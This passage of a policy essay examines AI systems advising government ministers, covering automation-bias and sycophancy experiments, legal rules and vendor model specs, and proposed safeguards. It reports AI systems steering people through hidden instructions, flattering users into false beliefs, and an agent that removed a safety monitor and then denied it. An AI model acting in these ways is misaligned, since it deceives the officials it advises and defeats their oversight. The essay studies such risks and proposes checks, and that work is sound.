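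The most detailed figures come from an experiment at the military academy at West Point. In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course to take part, and 236 did. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public, aged 25 or younger with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. The table covers the easier trials, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

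| | West Point cadets | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds, without advice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all AI-advised trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their own answer when the AI was right, as a share of all AI-advised trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

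The researchers interpret the figures in the last row as strong algorithm aversion, but the figure for good advice may exaggerate it. The number of trials is about what one would expect if they counted every easy trial with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, cadets who were already right, and had no reason to switch, would count as rejecting good advice. The figure for wrong advice doesn't have this problem, because it includes only people who changed their answer.

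Cadets were also much better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than a coin toss, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the gap remained in the third row's estimates, which adjust for practice scores. Testing also mattered more to cadets, who changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the advisor had been extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a person. This information made little difference to the public.

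Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin attribute the difference to West Point's training but say they can't prove this. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Cabinet ministers may be even less like the cadets, since most have had no training in using AI under pressure.

People who know a little about AI may be more likely to over-rely on its advice than people who know nothing about it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, and the comparison group came from this survey. The participants were members of the public, although people often cite the study as evidence about national security decisions. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Over-reliance was most common among people with limited knowledge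 and levelled off among the best informed. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. A half-day course might therefore make a cautious official overconfident, but the study compared different people at one time, so it can't show how a course would affect any of them.

Research on language models in public offices is mainly qualitative. Child welfare practitioners and researchers co-wrote *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026). They saw value in using models to find warning signs and likely developments in case documents, but concluded that the models couldn't replicate how caseworkers reach decisions through repeated discussion. The paper also warns that restrictive vendor contracts can make it hard for public employees to learn how a model works, which may lead them to over-rely on it.

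Advice is harder for a minister to check than for a cadet, who can look at the wing again. Even a year is not enough for a minister to check whether a wage subsidy will make employers hire. Earlier research that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite also found that people miss more of a system's mistakes when it is almost always right than when its accuracy varies. So as AI advisors improve, officials will probably catch a smaller share of their mistakes.

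### When members of the public defer

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton business school, call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), they gave 1,372 people reasoning questions that invite a quick wrong answer. A well-known example asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts if five machines make five parts in five minutes. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be wrong on some questions.

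In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got about 46% of the questions right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that access to the chatbot raised accuracy to 71% when the chatbot was right and lowered it to about 31% when the chatbot was wrong. People who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and incorrect advice about 80% of the time. Using the chatbot also made them more confident, even when they had followed its incorrect advice.

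These figures allow a rough estimate of how often people relied on the chatbot. Suppose they took its answer in a share e of cases and otherwise did as well as they would have alone. When the chatbot was right, their accuracy would be 46 + 54e, which equals 71 if e is 0.46. When it was wrong, their accuracy would be 46(1 − e), which equals 31 if e is 0.33. By this estimate, people relied on the chatbot in between a third and a half of cases in a first session, before reliance had time to grow as it does in Oberman's model.

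Most of that reliance was useful. The chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong, so access to it would raise average accuracy if it was right more than 37.5% of the time. Current models do far better than that on such questions. For an official who uses an honest advisor, the danger is the unusual case in which the advisor is wrong. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them after each question whether they were right reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

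*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) found no such deference. Members of the public entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including those who gave the advice.

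Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. It wrote about eight times as many words per conversation and was more likely to share facts about the charity. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A moderate effect is still possible, since the results are compatible with the AI lowering donations by as much as £10 or raising them by £1, compared with no advice.

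The AI also wasn't pursuing a goal. When the researchers asked the model itself how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation it accommodated the participant, and the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. An auditor who questions a government's AI advisor in isolation might therefore learn little about what it recommends to a particular minister.

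The two studies' results probably differ partly because the reasoning questions had right answers that many people didn't know, whereas the lottery participants already had a view about their own money. Before the conversation, they said how much they would give, and this strongly predicted what they gave afterwards. A minister's decision usually involves both kinds of question. The heating minister may have firm views on whether poor households should pay for the transition, but little idea how much heat pumps will cost in 2035. If the pattern carries over to ministers, an advisor could steer them more easily with cost estimates than with arguments about priorities.

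Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment that shows how much a deliberately misaligned advisor can steer people. The study, by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. In it, 233 people considered ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each decision had four options, one of which was best for the situation described. Some participants consulted a neutral AI, some consulted an AI with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and others consulted an AI that had the hidden instruction and also used established influence techniques.

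The misaligned advisors raised the odds that participants would prefer a worse option roughly five- to eightfold. The shift was up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of those who had used a misaligned advisor still called it helpful, so asking officials whether their advisor is helpful would miss most steering of this kind. A ministry would probably resist better than the participants, who had little at stake and couldn't ask a colleague. But its advisor would also have years to influence it.

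*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Fisher and colleagues in which people who used a politically biased model shifted their decisions about public spending toward its bias. This happened regardless of which party they supported, and most were unaware of it.

People want more from an advisor than to be told what to do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 British and American adults a questionnaire about their values and then advice from three AI advisors on eight everyday dilemmas. The first advisor recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured, but for reasons the participant cared less about. The second used the participant's own values to argue for the opposite decision. The third matched the participant on both values and decision. When asked which they would consult, participants chose the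 second most often, 40% of the time, which was about ten percentage points more than the first.

This suggests that some people want an advisor to challenge them, as long as it starts from what they care about. But the researchers inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire instead of asking, so some people may have chosen that advisor because they agreed with its recommendation. The preference also weakened when participants imagined using the advisors for new tasks. As the AI's role grew from giving advice to acting on its own, the share who wanted none of the three rose from 12% to 38%. A government that gives its advisor more autonomy might meet similar reluctance from its officials, though the tasks were hypothetical and participants lost nothing by refusing.

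Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations with Claude and found that severe potential for weakening people's control was rare. In some conversations, though, Claude used emphatic flattery to confirm users' beliefs that they had a grandiose identity or were the target of a campaign of persecution, a pattern that would be particularly dangerous if the user were a head of government. The study measured the potential for harm in the text, not what users later did.

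### Advice that flatters

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how leaders make decisions in crises, warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026) that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". Leaders have long had flatterers with obvious motives, but an AI system seems to have no motive for praising a president's plan, so its agreement looks like independent evidence.

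Suppose a president is 60% sure that a rival country will back down, and an independent analyst who is right 80% of the time agrees. By Bayes' rule, the president should now be about 86% sure (0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), where 0.48 is 0.6 × 0.8 and 0.08 is 0.4 × 0.2). If an advisor would have agreed whatever the facts were, its agreement is not evidence, and the president should stay at 60%. Mistaking that advisor for an independent analyst would therefore leave the president 26 percentage points too confident.

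AI models tend to take the user's side. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarises a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues that compared how 11 models and people answered requests for personal advice. People approved of the writer's actions in 39% of cases, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. In about 2,000 stories from an online forum where most members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI made participants surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again.

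Maier and colleagues object that the human answers came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people expect to argue. Their own study avoided this by pairing participants with strangers who had instructions similar to the AI's. The gap remained, with 87% of the AI advisors affirming the person's plan, compared with 47% of the human ones. But only 3% of the human advisors openly challenged the plan, and the AI never did.

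*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports the largest experiment on sycophantic AI advice, which tested 1,500 people on 30 kinds of decision. The AI flattered them and offered more arguments for whatever they already leaned toward. Its advice still moved people away from their initial leanings on average, contrary to what most of the experts surveyed had predicted. Making the AI more flattering weakened this effect. Participants didn't prefer more flattery, and leading models were not becoming more flattering over time.

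The results from Cheng's and Schwardmann's experiments are compatible. Flattery makes advice worse, but flattering advice that contains useful information can still be better than none. A president, however, usually has other advice. If the AI displaces an official who would have objected, the president may be worse off, even though the same AI would help someone deciding alone.

Officials who recognise an AI's flattery can still learn less because of it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models an AI that has more information than the person it advises and aims both to be accurate and to make that person feel well off. Such an AI tilts its advice toward what the person would like to believe. Someone who understands this can discount the predictable part of the tilt, but still learns less, because the advice varies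 less with the facts. Suppose the advisor calls heat pumps "broadly affordable" whether they cost €8,000 or €14,000, because the minister hopes they are cheap. A sceptical minister will know that the phrase is too optimistic but still won't know the price. Egorov and Sonin find that better-informed people receive less tilted advice, which is one reason for ministers to keep knowledgeable staff.

Flattery from an AI advisor would do more harm if ministers share the habit that Selten and colleagues found in police officers, who tended to follow advice only when it confirmed their first impression. A minister with this habit, whose advisor mostly confirms first impressions, will almost never change course because of the advice, even though the files will show years of consultation with an AI system.

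### Why flattery and steering need different remedies

A flattering advisor adjusts its advice to fit what the minister already thinks, while a steering advisor uses its advice to push the minister toward the future it is planning for. To help tell them apart, officials could ask the same question in two separate conversations, changing only what the advisor knows about the minister's opinion. The table shows what three kinds of advisor would probably say about a ban on gas boilers.

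| Advisor | If the minister favours the ban | If the minister opposes the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Gives its assessment | Gives the same assessment |
| Flatters | Supports the ban | Criticises the ban |
| Steers toward the 2045 target | Supports the ban | Supports the ban, with arguments chosen for this minister |

This test exposes an advisor that flatters officials, but one that steers them toward its own goal may look as consistent as an honest advisor. To detect steering, officials have to compare copies of the advisor that have different goals.

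Flattery and steering need different remedies. Staff can reduce flattery by leaving the minister's opinion out of the question or by asking for the best case against the minister's plan, but neither step removes the goal of an advisor that steers. A government can limit steering by changing that goal or by having people with no stake in it check the cost estimates, but an advisor with no standing goal can still flatter.

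Some remedies for flattery would make steering worse, and vice versa. Training a model to hold its position when a user objects makes an honest advisor more useful, but it also makes a steering advisor harder to resist. Telling an advisor to defer to the minister's views limits how far it can push the minister, but leads to more flattery. A ministry should therefore find out which problem it has before it asks the vendor for a more independent or a more obedient model.

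An advisor might also use flattery to steer officials. In the charity study, participants who saw their advisor as more flattering also saw it as less manipulative, whether the advisor was human or AI. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an advisor could make a minister less suspicious by agreeing on minor matters, then steer the minister's decision on the boiler ban.

### Testing human agency in strategy

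To keep human agency in strategy, officials need to see the alternatives to a recommendation, understand the reasons for it, be able to refuse it, and still be able to plan without the advisor. Researchers have measured refusal among officials but have done little to measure the other three.

The experiments on refusal lack the pressures of a real government. A cadet who ignored the AI lost nothing, whereas the UAE government assesses its ministers partly on how fast they adopt AI. A ministry could test its own officials the way airports test baggage screeners, by inserting images of fake weapons into the scans and counting how many they catch. In training exercises, the ministry could insert a few recommendations with serious errors. If officials accept most of them, their formal right to refuse offers little protection.

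Participants in Sabour's experiment saw all four options, and the misaligned advisors still moved many toward a worse one. Officials who receive a list of options written by the advisor are in a weaker position, because they may never learn what it left out. The West Point experiment couldn't measure errors of this kind, in which people fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. A ministry could have staff list their own options before they open the advisor's report, then count how many never reach the minister.

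The experiments also offer little evidence on whether people understand an advisor's reasons. Selten's officers reported how far they trusted explained recommendations, and the participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* chose between advisors with different reasons. People can like or trust an argument without understanding it. In a better test, staff would ask an official which fact, if changed, would reverse the recommendation. They would then change that fact and run the advisor again to see whether the official was right. They would need several runs, since models often give different answers to the same question.

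The best evidence on loss of skill comes from medicine. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study, by Budzyń and colleagues, of doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After Polish clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before. The study had no randomised control group, so something else may have contributed. Still, the doctors were experienced specialists, and the decline appeared within months.

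Nobody seems to have run a similar study of officials who plan strategy. Doctors examine patients every day and can count what they find, but a ministry may write a heating strategy once in ten years, and its quality is much harder to score. A ministry could have a team plan for a real probleach year without the advisor, and ask outside reviewers to compare the results with plans from before the advisor arrived. For a fair comparison, those earlier plans would need to come from similar exercises. Governments that already use an advisor could still compare their teams with those in departments that don't use it yet.

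## What rules permit, and the case for and against permission

Most rules on government use of AI protect people whose cases an official decides, such as applicants for a benefit. These rules mostly don't cover advice on national strategy, which involves no applicant. The companies that build the models have written rules that come closer to addressing the problem, but a government can't easily check whether a model follows them.

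### Laws built around individual cases

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for a longer list of high-risk uses. One ban, in force since February 2025, covers manipulative or deceptive techniques. A regulator must show that the system appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, that the person then made a decision they otherwise wouldn't have, and that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to, but it doesn't have to prove that anyone intended harm.

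Suppose the heating ministry's AI advisor puts the high cost of heat pumps in old stone houses in an annex, and the minister approves the ban on gas boilers. It is unclear whether this counts as deception, because the minister could have read the figure. The regulator would also have to show that the minister would have refused had the figure been on the first page, and few ministers would want to testify that software had misled them. The ban on deception is therefore unlikely to stop an advisor from putting true figures where they may be missed, though it may stop one from inventing figures.

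The Act's high-risk list covers eight areas, including policing, education, hiring and public benefits. A system that decides which pensioners get a heating allowance is probably on it, but one that recommends abolishing the allowance is not. The list also includes AI meant to influence how people vote, so the Act protects voters from AI persuasion more than it protects ministers. The European Commission can add uses, but only within the eight areas. One of these, justice and democratic processes, might be wide enough to cover advice to a cabinet.

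The duties for high-risk systems, such as keeping logs and allowing human oversight, haven't begun. As the National Law Review reported, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act excludes systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European version of Thunderforge would therefore be exempt, but an advisor that served both the defence and energy ministries would not.

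A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 for companies that build general-purpose models, comes closer to describing steering. Companies that sign the safety part have to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which the code defines to include possible targets who make high-stakes decisions. But this duty falls on the vendor, who may never see the standing instructions a ministry adds after buying the model.

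In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires safeguards such as testing and an impact assessment for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, access to services, safety or critical infrastructure. AI that advises on a national heating plan could qualify. But the agency could argue that its head makes the decision and treats the advice as one input among many. Whether the safeguards apply would then depend on how much the head relies on the advice, which the agency has no duty to measure. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems.

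An executive order of July 2025 also requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That should rule out a hidden ideological goal, though people would disagree about whether ending gas heating is ideological. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* endorses both requirements and suggests refining them and putting them into law.

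Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it, so an AI that only gives advice can still fall under it. Departments assess a system's likely impact, and a person has to make the final decision when that impact is high. But the directive covers only administrative decisions, which affect the legal rights, privileges or interests of a client, such as someone applying for a visa.

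| What the AI does | EU AI Act | US memorandum | Canadian directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides which pensioners get a heating allowance | Probably high-risk, with duties from December 2027 | High-impact | Covered |
| Advises the cabinet on heating all homes without gas by 2045 | Mainly the ban on manipulation | High-impact only if the advice is a principal basis for the decision | Not covered |
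| Plans a military campaign | Excluded if the system is purely military | Excluded | Not covered |

This gap exists because a court can compare an individual decision with the law, as it does when a pensioner appeals after being refused the allowance, but has no similar standard for a national strategy. Judges therefore mostly leave strategy to governments, which voters then judge. This works less well if an advisor has shaped the strategy, because voters can remove the minister but the next one may get the same advisor. The strategy also determines what happens in individual cases later. If the cabinet abolishes the allowance, a pensioner can usually complain only that an official applied the new rule wrongly.

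Military advice has even fewer rules. According to Forethought, no specific US regulation covers general-purpose AI systems in the military, and the Defense Department could withdraw its directive on autonomous weapons at any time.

An international limit may be emerging. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, and both governments published it.

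Even if it were put in writing, the new understanding would hardly restrict an AI advisor. A commander is involved in the decision whether they choose among three plans drafted by an AI or approve its only plan after ten seconds. A stricter agreement could require staff officers to draft at least one of the plans, but neither country could easily check whether the other complied.

### What the companies' own rules allow

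The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). The document's fixed rules come first, then OpenAI's messages, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then those from the user. The model may pursue only goals that follow from these instructions. It must not steer users toward an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis or by concealing relevant facts. By that standard, the advisor that buried the cost of heat pumps broke the rules if it did so for a goal of its own.

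A ministry may give the model a standing goal, but the model may not choose an end state for itself. Developer instructions outrank user requests, which causes trouble when ministers change. In a government system, the developer could be a contractor, while the minister is an ordinary user. If the contractor's instructions name a 2045 target and a new minister asks the advisor to drop it, the advisor keeps the target. OpenAI notes that users may not know such instructions exist. A government can avoid this problem by letting each new minister read and change the instructions.

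OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT. This commitment may not extend to an advisor that a ministry builds on the model, because the ministry writes its own instructions.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the rules in October 2026 around five values, one of which is human agency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a new passage that applies directly to a backward planner, warning against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". The model may point out consequences people have overlooked, but it must not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. It must also support attempts to correct it or shut it down,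 and report its disagreements openly. Mowshowitz finds the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

Published rules show what a company is aiming for, but models can still break them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A week before updating the Spec, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

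Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment and less on fixed rules. It says Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and should not pursue hidden agendas. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, it should treat that as a warning sign of manipulation. Claude may keep a developer's instructions confidential but shouldn't deny having any. A minister who asks whether a Claude-based advisor has such instructions should therefore get an honest answer, though perhaps not the instructions themselves.

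Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone gain illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. Its reasoning is that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI could replace them. Forethought makes the same argument and points to the South Korean commanders who refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024.

Such a refusal could be valuable in a coup, but it requires the advisor to judge what is legitimate. Suppose a government postpones an election during a war. National constitutions may differ on whether this is allowed, and the advisor may have only the government's account of the facts. Forethought supports further work on "law-following AI", which would put the law ahead of its instructions. This standard depends less on the advisor's own judgment, but someone still has to decide which laws count and how the AI should interpret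 them. Anthropic also acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution it wrote for its AI, so a ministry should ask its vendor which rules the ministry's version follows.

The companies don't intend to settle these questions alone. OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships leave hard choices, such as those about using force, to governments that are accountable to their publics and act within the rule of law. Forethought points out that vendors may also be unable to see how a government uses their models, because contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

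### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued in public about how much people should let AI decide. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. Mills also cited a past remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about life-critical decisions: "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight and that Amodei has often argued for human control.

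Executives at rival companies had already spoken against such a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the idea "terrible", according to Castro (2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Amodei responded to the report on the day it appeared and called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He said he opposes AI governing society but thinks it is often desirable for AI to complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report.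 The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks.

The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, since both sell systems that take over more and more work and both say that people should stay in control. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will eventually run companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his explanation that people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

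Amodei's distinction is useful, but an advisor with a standing goal doesn't fall clearly on either side of it. Planning how to heat homes without gas is a task, yet the plan affects how millions of people live and what they pay. Whether the advisor is governing depends on who can change the goal and whether officials could reject the plan and make another.

People who favour handing more decisions to AI often compare them to driving, arguing that people should drive less once self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers. That argument relies on nearly everyone agreeing that a car should avoid accidents, and on cars making enough trips to compare accident rates. A country tries only one heating strategy in twenty years, and people disagree about what it is for. The argument might justify leaving forecasts of heat-pump prices to an AI, because someone can check them every year,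 but it doesn't work for deciding how much poor households should pay.

### Four policies a government could adopt

A government could ban AI advisors from planning backward. The best argument for a complete ban is caution, because an AI planning backward can treat the minister's consent as one more condition to meet, and nobody has tested what years of such advice would do to a government. But the ban would be very hard to enforce. An official can ask what would have to happen before 2045 without using any special term, and a forward plan written with the target in mind looks much the same. The ban would also give up benefits such as the finding that the Region of Zealand could reach its goal only if it saved energy. A ban on plans that include steps to win over officials would be narrower and easier to enforce, because a reader can find such steps in the text.

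Allowing only one-off plans would keep most of the benefits. The ministry gets its timetable for boilers and installers, and the exchange ends. The advisor therefore gains nothing by building trust for later, and a bad plan affects only one report. However, a single report can still steer the minister, and staff could easily bypass the rule by accident. If they attach last year's plan to every new request, the advisor receives the 2045 target each time, which recreates a standing goal. The rule would therefore have to cover stored notes and attachments as well as instructions.

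The case for allowing standing goals under conditions is that governments forget their targets. A checklist could remind officials of a target, but only if they notice that a proposal affects it. An advisor could see that a new building code would occupy the installers needed for the heating plan, even if the officials who wrote the code never thought about heating. A goal the ministry has declared is also easier to audit than an unwritten preference.

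Human advisors with standing goals already exist. Britain's Climate Change Act, which set the country's 2050 target, also created the Climate Change Committee. Its experts advise on emissions limits and report to Parliament on progress every year, and the government has to respond. This shows that a democracy can accept an advisor with a standing goal. But the committee is small, publishes its advice, and can be questioned by members of Parliament. An AI advisor could answer thousands of officials in private, so giving it the committee's legal status would not make its work as visible to the public.

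The main objection to this policy is that the people who must enforce its conditions may lack the time, skill or independence to do so. A ministry could formally meet every condition while its officials accept whatever the advisor recommends. Nobody has yet tested a full set of conditions on a working advisor.

Leaving the choice to each ministry would allow for their different needs. A transport ministry with a thirty-year rail project may need continuity, while a foreign ministry may need to drop an aim overnight. Different choices would also produce evidence, as long as ministries recorded them. But a minister who is committed to a project is a poor judge of whether an advisor should promote it. The choice may also harm other ministries. If the housing and heating advisors both plan to hire the same 20,000 builders, each may advise its minister to sign contracts first, and the government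 could end up bidding against itself. At a minimum, central government would need to keep a register of every advisor's standing goals.

One-off plans are the easiest of these to defend as a general rule for now, because their mistakes are easier to contain. Exceptions make most sense where forgetting would do lasting harm and parliament has already put the goal into law, as with a climate target. Exceptions are harder to justify for a military campaign, where secrecy prevents much outside checking and an opponent reacts to every move.

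### Conditions for a standing goal

Resets, MONA and caps on reliance limit what an advisor can gain from steering. A government also needs conditions on how it sets, checks and ends the advisor's goal.

Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, offer a starting point. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. In practice, officials should:

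- decide what to use the model for, and stay able to work without it
- check its output against original sources
- name a person who answers for each decision to which it contributed
- look for groups and views that it has left out
- disclose how they used it, in more detail the more it affected the substance

These are sensible rules for one-off plans. But Fourie and colleagues compare a model to a calculator, which doesn't keep a goal from one calculation to the next. They also divide policymaking into collecting, interpreting and synthesising information, and drafting policy. Choosing an aim isn't one of those functions. A government that allows standing goals would have to extend the principles. For example, it could name a person who answers for the advisor's standing instructions as well as for each decision, because a goal can influence many small decisions that nobody considers important.

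An elected body should set the goal. Auditors could then compare the advisor's instructions with the text that parliament approved and ask about anything that appears only in the instructions. This would catch an official or contractor who quietly added an aim. It would miss many of the choices made in turning an aim into a number, unless parliament also voted on the measure and on forbidden methods, such as making benefits harder to claim. Even then, auditors would have to test the advice for preferences that the vendor trained into the model, because those don't appear in the instructions.

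The goal should also have an expiry date. Forethought suggests sunset clauses for government-led AI projects, so that an arrangement ends unless lawmakers renew it. A standing goal could lapse six months after each election unless the new parliament votes to keep it. That would remove forgotten goals and give later voters a say, but it wouldn't cancel contracts signed before the date. It might even encourage them, because an advisor whose goal is about to lapse has a reason to recommend signing before it does. Outgoing US administrations are known for rushing out "midnight regulations" in their last months, and some of the models in Payne's crisis games took bigger risks when they had a deadline. The government could require a second opinion on any irreversible commitment in the goal's final year.

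A plan for abandoning the goal would make the cost of changing course visible. Suppose one heating plan costs €10 billion and another costs €9 billion. If a later government cancels halfway through, it will have spent half the money and will owe a cancellation fee of €1 billion under the dearer plan or €6 billion under the cheaper one. With a 30% chance of cancellation, the expected costs are:

dearer plan: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (5 + 1) = €8.8 billion

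cheaper plan: 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × (4.5 + 6) = €9.45 billion

Once the chance of cancellation is included, the plan that looked €1 billion more expensive has an expected cost €0.65 billion lower than the alternative. Its expected cost is lower whenever the chance of cancellation is above about 18%. An advisor that scores plans only by their chance of reaching the end state leaves out exit costs, so officials should ask for the exit cost of every option.

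The ministry also has to know that the advisor will stop pursuing a goal once parliament drops it. Once a year, staff could tell a copy of the advisor that parliament has dropped the goal, leave its notes in place, and check whether its advice still favours the old target. This drill could catch the failure Menon and colleagues found when they changed a model's instructions halfway through a run, but it can't show whether officials have lost the habit of thinking about alternatives.

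Rival advisors from separate suppliers could expose a bias that comes from one company. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei warned that AI companies could use their products to influence their users. But two models trained on much the same literature will share some mistakes. Suppose each advisor misses 20% of the serious flaws in a plan. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 4%. If half of the flaws each one misses come from shared assumptions, which neither can detect, both miss about 11%. A second advisor still helps, but less than it would if the mistakes were independent. It would probably help more if staff gave it no target, or asked it to make the best case for a different one, and had people who disagree with the plan review both reports.

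Publishing the advisor's assumptions would let outsiders challenge them. They could see, for example, that Zealand's limit of 129 petajoules depended on importing no biomass, or that a climate plan relied on a 5% discount rate. But the important assumptions can be hard to find in a list of 400, so the ministry should say which few would reverse the recommendation if they changed. Publication wouldn't reveal which true facts the advisor chose to emphasise. It can also raise costs, because a company that knows what the government expects to pay for a power line has little reason to bid lower. Military assumptions would have to go to a smaller group with security clearance.

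Legislators should be able to see records of what officials asked the advisor and what it answered. Forethought proposes logging US government use of AI and treating the logs as federal records, so that agencies couldn't delete them at will. It also suggests using software to report suspicious AI behaviour to oversight bodies, protecting whistleblowers who talk to Congress, and giving the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, more capacity to examine AI in national security.

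These records would help auditors spot an advisor that keeps favouring one power-line company. If three companies are equally good, the chance that an unbiased advisor recommends the same one eight times in a row is about one in 2,200. Auditors would therefore need only a small sample to notice the pattern, provided they thought to count the recommendations. If 5,000 officials each ask ten questions a day, 20 auditors who each read 100 exchanges a day will see 4% of them. They could use another AI to search the rest, preferably from a different supplier. The records would not include questions that officials ask a chatbot on a private phone.

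Access to the advisor's records may also discourage ministers from asking frank questions, including useful ones about how their plan could fail, if they expect their opponents to read them all. Many parliaments handle a similar problem with intelligence services by giving a small cross-party committee access to secret material. A committee of that kind could see the advisor's records years before the public does.

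Legislators still need a reason to ask for the records. Forethought expects more oversight in the United States when the president's opponents control Congress, which they will from January 2027, and suggests using the annual defence and intelligence bills to pass new rules. A duty to keep the records would matter most in later years when one party holds both the presidency and Congress and legislators have less reason to ask for them.
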